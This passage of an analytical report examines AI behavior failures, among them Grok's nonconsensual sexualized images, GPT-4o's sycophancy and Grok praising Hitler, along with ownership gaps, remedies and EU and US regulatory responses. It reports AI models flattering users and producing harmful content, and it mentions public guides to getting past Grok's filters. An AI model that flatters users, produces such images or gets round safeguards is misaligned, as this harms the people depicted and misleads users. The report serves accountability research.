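In early January, xAI limited image generation and editing with Grok to paying users. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this did not prevent the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, xAI went further and announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

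Later that month, a group of state attorneys general wrote that xAI's restrictions appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. But Virginia alleges that users could still make them through Grok's separate app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes tests reported by Reuters in which Grok continued to produce sexualized images even when the user said the subject had not consented.

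In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some users will get around any filter, but hosting the deepfakes is harder to excuse because xAI could search its own website for them.

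### The official responses

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the case. On February 3 it determined that xAI, the model's developer, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so the case concerns only X, the platform that carried the images. Ofcom then announced that its researchers would use test accounts to audit how Grok behaved on X.

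In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X had fixed a separate weakness in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no findings yet on whether X broke the law. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December 2026. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it, and suggests that Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. An EU ban on AI tools for creating fake nude images took effect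 the same week.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia's attorney general wrote that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", and Oregon's made nearly the same accusation in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026). Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so for now they add less new evidence than their language suggests. If they reach discovery, the companies' documents could show who set the limits on Imagine.

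The company rejects this account. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and blamed the misuse on "bad actors" who had found ways around its safeguards, which it said it had quickly strengthened. That explanation fits cases where users worked out elaborate tricks to evade the filters, but it fits the first weeks less well, when a plain request for a bikini was enough.

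### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, during these investigations. The AI business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, and SpaceX also controls X. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, American securities law required it to disclose its risks, and those disclosures include some of the frankest official statements about Grok.

Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April that SpaceX had warned it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations into abusive images. In its filing, SpaceX said the spicy mode presented "heightened risks", including explicit content and harm to the company's reputation, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside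 $530 million for possible losses from litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. The warnings show that SpaceX understood the danger of the spicy mode and still offered it, though they are not admissions of wrongdoing, because companies list risks broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The filing gives less information about the people responsible. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the filing did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The June framework does not supply the missing information, because it still does not name its risk owners and its four main areas of risk are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Musk, who runs SpaceX and had complained that Grok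 was too restricted, is the executive who clearly has authority over both Grok and X.

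## What the failures have in common, where they differ and which remedies fit

Users brought all five failures between February 2024 and July 2025 to public attention, rather than the companies' own checks, although some OpenAI testers had sensed a problem beforehand.

| Failure | Layer at fault | Who controlled it | Check that should have caught it | Who noticed | Time until stopped | Change that followed |
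|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's false images, February 2024 | Rewriting of requests, most likely | Gemini app team, probably with Responsible AI staff | A test with historical scenes | Users on X | About three weeks | Standard launch requirements; the app later joined Google DeepMind |
| Grok's omitted sources, February 2025 | System prompt | One employee, according to xAI | Approval by a second person | A user on X | Unknown, but soon after users complained | None announced |
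| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Post-training | Post-training researchers | A sycophancy test, or expert testers with the power to delay | Some testers, then users | About five days | A sycophancy test; a promise to block releases over behavior |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | Someone with access, still unnamed | Approval that nobody can skip | Users on X | Less than a day | Public prompts; promises of stricter review and constant monitoring |
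| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Joining code, with weak post-training behind it | Engineers who ran the bot | A test of the complete prompt on hateful threads | Users on X, and xAI staff by the morning | About 16 hours | A hate speech filter; unspecified checks before release |

The faults were in four different layers, so no check on a single layer could have caught them all. Each fault's duration depended more on how visible it was than on how hard it was to stop. Google only had to switch off images of people, but took about three weeks because complaints grew slowly. xAI could delete a line of its prompt in minutes, but the February line might have stayed for months if nobody had asked Grok to print its instructions.

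### Who owned each behavior

For each failure, the three questions about ownership have these answers:

| Failure | Who could change the behavior? | Who had the job of checking it? | Who could stop it? | Ownership gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | The app team and whoever trained the rewriter | Several teams, mostly looking for stereotypes and harmful content | Unnamed launch approvers, apparently not the staff who raised concerns | Partial |
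| Grok, February | Anyone allowed to edit the prompt | Unclear | Unclear | Probable |
| GPT-4o | Post-training researchers | Model Behavior, without a test | Probably product leaders, not Model Behavior | Yes |
| Grok, May | Anyone able to edit the live prompt | Reviewers of prompt changes | The same reviewers, if they had seen the edit | Not clearly |
| Grok, July | Bot engineers and post-training researchers | Testers of new models; unclear for code updates | Unclear | Possible |

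GPT-4o is the only clear case, and OpenAI looks worst here partly because it admitted the most. xAI has said so little about its procedures that, where the entries are "unclear", its arrangement could be better than OpenAI's or much worse.

The July failure is the hardest to classify. If xAI did not extend its tests of new models to code changes, it had made someone responsible for Grok's behavior at model launches but not at software updates.

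### Five explanations

The idea that no team owned the behavior explains the GPT-4o failure well. It only partly explains the Gemini failure, because Google's staff had put a lot of work into how Gemini depicted people. If xAI's account is true, it doesn't explain Grok's May failure, because the person who made the edit bypassed reviewers who were already responsible for checking such changes.

*A missing test* is best supported as an explanation at Google and OpenAI, where people in charge more or less admitted it. It explains the Grok edits of February and May less well, since they came after the release of Grok 3. It also doesn't explain why nobody at OpenAI built a test for sycophancy, when the company had a rule against it and could have used public test data. Somebody has to be responsible for turning a rule into a test, so a missing test may be a symptom of an ownership gap rather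 than a separate cause.

Only in the GPT-4o case is there good evidence that a company put product metrics ahead of a warning. OpenAI wrote that it released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", despite its testers' doubts. At Google, the best-documented warning was about stereotypes, and nobody has shown that usage figures determined how the company responded. No warning before any of the three Grok failures has become public.

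*Haste* is a plausible cause of the Gemini failure and of Grok's July failure, which came after xAI had changed Grok's instructions repeatedly within days of a major launch. It may also explain the February edit to Grok, which looks like a quick fix for an embarrassing answer. It doesn't explain the GPT-4o failure, because OpenAI's problem was running the wrong tests rather than testing too briefly. Nor does it explain Grok's May failure, since nobody has pointed to a deadline that would account for its comments about South Africa.

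The last explanation is that *leadership wanted something close to the result*. Critics usually say this about Musk, who had publicly demanded a less "woke" chatbot before the July posts, but a milder version is true of the other companies. Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people, and Raghavan defended that aim even while apologizing. OpenAI wanted people to enjoy ChatGPT and return to it. At each company, the model went further in a direction that managers had approved of. This explains the direction of the errors, and perhaps why staff were slow to see them as errors. It explains less well how the errors reached the public, because a company can want a friendlier chatbot and still have someone check that it isn't too friendly. It is also unproven for the South African edit, which matched Musk's interests but which nobody has traced to him.

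### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the phrase to technology. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He wanted to ask instead whether each official helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

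Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also suggested describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to find the person responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped a safety precaution on the well. He rejected the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone. In his view, executives who plead ignorance of a particular mistake are still responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

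Gemini fits the problem best, since even Solana's sources inside Google could not name a person responsible. GPT-4o fits less well than it seems to. Many engineers contributed small changes to the update, and perhaps none of them alone caused the flattery. But Thompson's advice still leads to the narrower question of who decided to release HH after testers had said it felt off. OpenAI presumably knows the answer but has not published it, and a clearer division of responsibility would not fix that secrecy.

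The February and May edits to Grok barely fit, because xAI's account of each involves one person. The July failure is somewhere in between. Different people may have written the old instructions, left them in the software, released the update and trained the model.

Thompson also criticized the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, for deliberately not blaming individuals. One of its leaders later explained that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thought such an account was a poor guide for future decision makers, and the same objection applies to post-mortems that use "we" throughout. Employees do describe mistakes more honestly when they don't expect punishment, but a company could name the *role* that approved a release without exposing an employee to public anger.

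### The failures that nobody saw

These five cases can be studied because they became public. If OpenAI had rejected an even more flattering model in 2024, or a reviewer at xAI had refused a bad prompt edit, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. The sample contains only checks that failed, so it can't show how often the same checks worked. It also can't show that unclear responsibility causes failures, because companies may have released many harmless updates under equally unclear arrangements. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) found it plausible that gaps in responsibility had contributed to some recorded AI incidents, but knew of no public data that could confirm it.

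The same problem makes ignored warnings look more damning than they may be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases 100 updates in a year and five have a serious fault. Its expert testers voice unease about four of those five and 20 of the 95 good ones. A journalist investigating the five failures would find an ignored warning in four, but the testers gave 24 warnings in total and only one in six was right. Judging whether OpenAI was careless with its testers' doubts about HH requires knowing how often they had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine.

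These cases are also biased toward conspicuous failures. Gemini's images of Black Nazis and Grok's references to itself as MechaHitler were easy to share as screenshots, while the March version of GPT-4o, reportedly also sycophantic, caused no comparable outcry. A remedy that would have prevented all five public failures might still do little about a model that is slightly too agreeable for a year.

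### Which remedy would have prevented which failure

| Remedy | Gemini | Grok, February | GPT-4o | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside the model-building group | Doubtful | No | Possibly | No | Possibly, through better post-training |
| Separate team with a veto | Possibly | No, unless it approved prompt edits | Probably, if it listened to the testers | No, if someone could bypass it | Only if it approved code updates |
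| Behavior made launch-blocking | Only with a test for historical accuracy | No | Probably | No | Only if a code update counted as a launch |
| Control over prompt changes | No | Very likely | No | Very likely, if nobody could skip it | Only if reviewers read the complete prompt |
| Named responsible executive | Not by itself | Not by itself | Possibly | Not by itself | Not by itself |

These are judgments about events that didn't happen, and the "possibly" entries in particular could be wrong. Still, no row has a clear yes in more than two columns.

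### Safety staff inside the model-building group or outside it

Thompson argued that the people who oversee an organization should be independent of it and know it well. He saw that these requirements conflict, because the best knowledge often comes from years inside the organization and from friends who still work there. Google and OpenAI face the same conflict with their safety staff, who know more about a model if they work in the group that builds it but can object more freely if they don't.

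The GPT-4o failure is the best argument for putting safety staff on the teams that build models, since they could have questioned its reward signals before training. But the Gemini failure weighs against this, because the Responsible AI team had reportedly championed the prompt rewriter, and people who help build something tend to look for the problems it was meant to solve rather than others.

Banks and airlines have a standard way to combine the two arrangements, called the *three lines* model. The first line consists of the managers who make the product, who are also responsible for its risks. The second line supports them with specialist knowledge, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports directly to the board.

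The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organization used it. In 2022, he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories used it. He proposed that research leads and product managers act as the builders, under one senior executive, because splitting final responsibility between several executives can dilute it. Risk and legal teams would be the reviewers. He advised companies not to give that job to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk.

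Schuett's description of how gaps arise fits these cases closely. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, or the responsible person may lack the expertise, information or time. Auditors could find such gaps before anything goes wrong. For example, an auditor at OpenAI in early 2025 could have checked which test covered each rule in the Model Spec, and would have found none for the rule against sycophancy.

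The three lines of defense model has known weaknesses. Reviewers can be too close to the people who make the profits, or not skilled enough to challenge them. They also may not realize that they see only what the builders choose to show them, a mistake that a reviewer of xAI's code change in July could easily have made. Schuett quotes another complaint, from Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. He still thought it would probably uncover some gaps, which seems reasonable but is unproven.

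Under this model, reviewers can challenge a release but do not automatically get a veto. In the invented example above, a team that used a veto to block every update its testers disliked would delay 24 releases to stop four bad ones. Taking two days to investigate each one would be a small drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but if each delay lasted two months, managers would soon take the veto away.

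Management can also abolish a separate team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. The Next Web lists two more teams that OpenAI has closed since. These teams worked mainly on the dangers of future AI rather than on ChatGPT's tone, but a behavior team with a veto would be just as easy to close.

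Researchers who understand flattery should probably help choose the reward signals, while a small, separate team runs the final test and has the power to delay the release. That team needs access to the exact system that users will get, including the prompt.

### Launch rules, prompt control and a named executive

Letting behavior problems block a launch fits the GPT-4o failure better than it fits the other failures. This works best when the company sets the threshold before it sees the score. Otherwise managers can decide afterwards that a decline is tolerable, as OpenAI did with its self-harm scores in August 2026. They may be right, but a rule that allows this does little to block launches.

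A launch rule also covers only launches, and none of the three Grok failures clearly began with one. To cover such failures, a company would have to treat any change to the text the model receives as a small launch. A few hundred automated questions would be enough to test most edits, and larger ones would need a full review.

Controlling prompt changes is the easiest of these remedies and the most likely to have prevented two Grok failures. It would not have helped with Gemini, because Google had knowingly built the diversity rule into the product, or with GPT-4o, because the fault was in its training.

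It's harder to say what a named executive would have achieved. Raghavan ran the division that made the Gemini app, and Turley oversaw the GPT-4o update, so both companies already had a senior person responsible for the product. Neither is known to have had a specific duty to ask whether the model's behavior was acceptable. Thompson would make particular people responsible for how the work is organized, which is more precise than naming someone to blame. They would have to notice, for example, that reviews are optional or that a rule has no test. If they didn't fix the problem, it would be clear whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to the eventual failure.

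This only works if somebody can hold the executive to account. It has always been fairly clear that Musk is in charge of xAI, but his authority did not prevent its failures. An outside body with legal powers can hold him to account in ways his employees cannot. Two groups of officials have made demands about how AI companies assign responsibility.

### The European code's rules on responsibility

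The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, commits signatories to defining who manages risk. The four jobs, described earlier, closely resemble the three lines: owners, monitors and people who provide assurance, with a board committee overseeing them. The code's text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds that signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of such a culture include staff being able to challenge decisions and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

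Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to the European Commission. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters reported it would in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That chapter contains the rules on responsibility, so all three companies have accepted them. Signing was voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code.

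Ordinary model behavior mostly falls outside these rules. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the examples include risks to public mental health and risks from hateful or false content, which seem to fit the GPT-4o and Grok failures. But a risk counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter people or praise Hitler. A company could therefore consider flattery, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and leave nobody in charge of it.

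The May edit to Grok is perhaps the failure most likely to be covered by the chapter, which defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. An instruction to insert a political claim into unrelated answers might qualify if whoever wrote it meant to change people's minds, but false pictures of senators almost certainly would not.

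The rules on reporting incidents may be more useful for model behavior. A signatory must report to the EU's AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health, or within 10 days if someone died. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a final report that includes a root cause analysis. Regulators could then learn things about a sycophantic model that a public post-mortem leaves out, although the public might not.

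The companies' latest reorganizations fit the responsibility rules to different degrees. The code's standard arrangement keeps the executive who monitors risk separate from research, but OpenAI's Mia Glaese is now vice president of both research and safety. If OpenAI counts her as that executive, it would have to justify its different arrangement, though it could also give the job to someone else. Google moved its AI responsibility team to global affairs, which separates monitors from builders more clearly, even though the team feared losing visibility into the models.

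The European Commission has been able to enforce the law since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

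On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for makers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help a tester whose warning is not acted on. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was concerned with whether companies could control their agents, rather than with how chatbots talk to people.

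The main step on responsibility so far has been an explanatory document, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28. It interprets the commitment and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs. It focuses on those jobs because "the need for clarification is greatest here". So more than a year after the companies signed, it was still unclear what they had agreed to.

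A deeper problem, according to Martino Lena, is that companies make many choices that affect safety, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but nothing compels them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public list of such decisions, which would let the AI Office compare companies without telling them what to decide. The idea suits model behavior well. The list could show, for example, that a company decided to release a model although its sycophancy score had got worse, which the company can at present report as a row in a table.

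Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would be one way to avoid Thompson's conflict, because the inspectors would learn how the company works without being paid by it.

### The letter from US attorneys general

On December 9, the Attorneys General (2025) of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026.

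The letter covers ordinary model behavior far more directly than the European code does. Its definition of sycophancy uses wording from OpenAI's own post-mortem, including the parts about fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The letter defines a "delusional" output as any that is false or likely to mislead the user, including a model's claim to be human. Read literally, this definition would cover Gemini's picture of a Black woman as a senator in 1850. It is probably too broad to enforce as written, since every chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong.

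Several of the demands concern responsibility:

- Companies should name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs and for product releases.
- They should judge employees and leaders partly on safety, "instead of just user growth or revenue".
- They should "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety".
- They should protect employees and contractors who raise concerns.

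The attorneys general also wanted tests before release, independent audits, procedures for recalling a dangerous model, and a public log of incidents. Companies would have to notify users exposed to harmful outputs. OpenAI did part of this when it introduced its sycophancy test.

The demand to separate revenue from safety seems aimed at cases like HH, where OpenAI used return visits to choose between models. But it might not have stopped HH, because OpenAI had not treated ChatGPT's tone as a safety matter. A company can obey such a rule and still let product staff decide everything it classifies as personality. Naming an executive responsible for product releases avoids that loophole, because someone has to sign off on a release however the company classifies the problem.

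Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that joint letters like the one to these 13 companies have no legal force, but put companies on notice before possible lawsuits. A company that has been warned would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the risk. The attorneys general argued that existing laws already apply, including laws against defective products and unfair business practices.

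The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) does not list California as a signatory, though Google, OpenAI and xAI all received their copies there. California acted separately against xAI a month later over Grok's sexualized images.

It is unclear how many companies agreed to the changes by the deadline. Some states have since moved from requests to legal action. In 2026, 42 attorneys general, not necessarily those who signed the letter, sent OpenAI a subpoena that covers its internal policies. Eight states have sued OpenAI, and Virginia and Oregon, which both signed the letter, have sued Musk's companies. These cases don't directly enforce the 16 demands, but they may partly achieve the one about named executives, because investigators and courts can compel OpenAI to disclose who approved HH.
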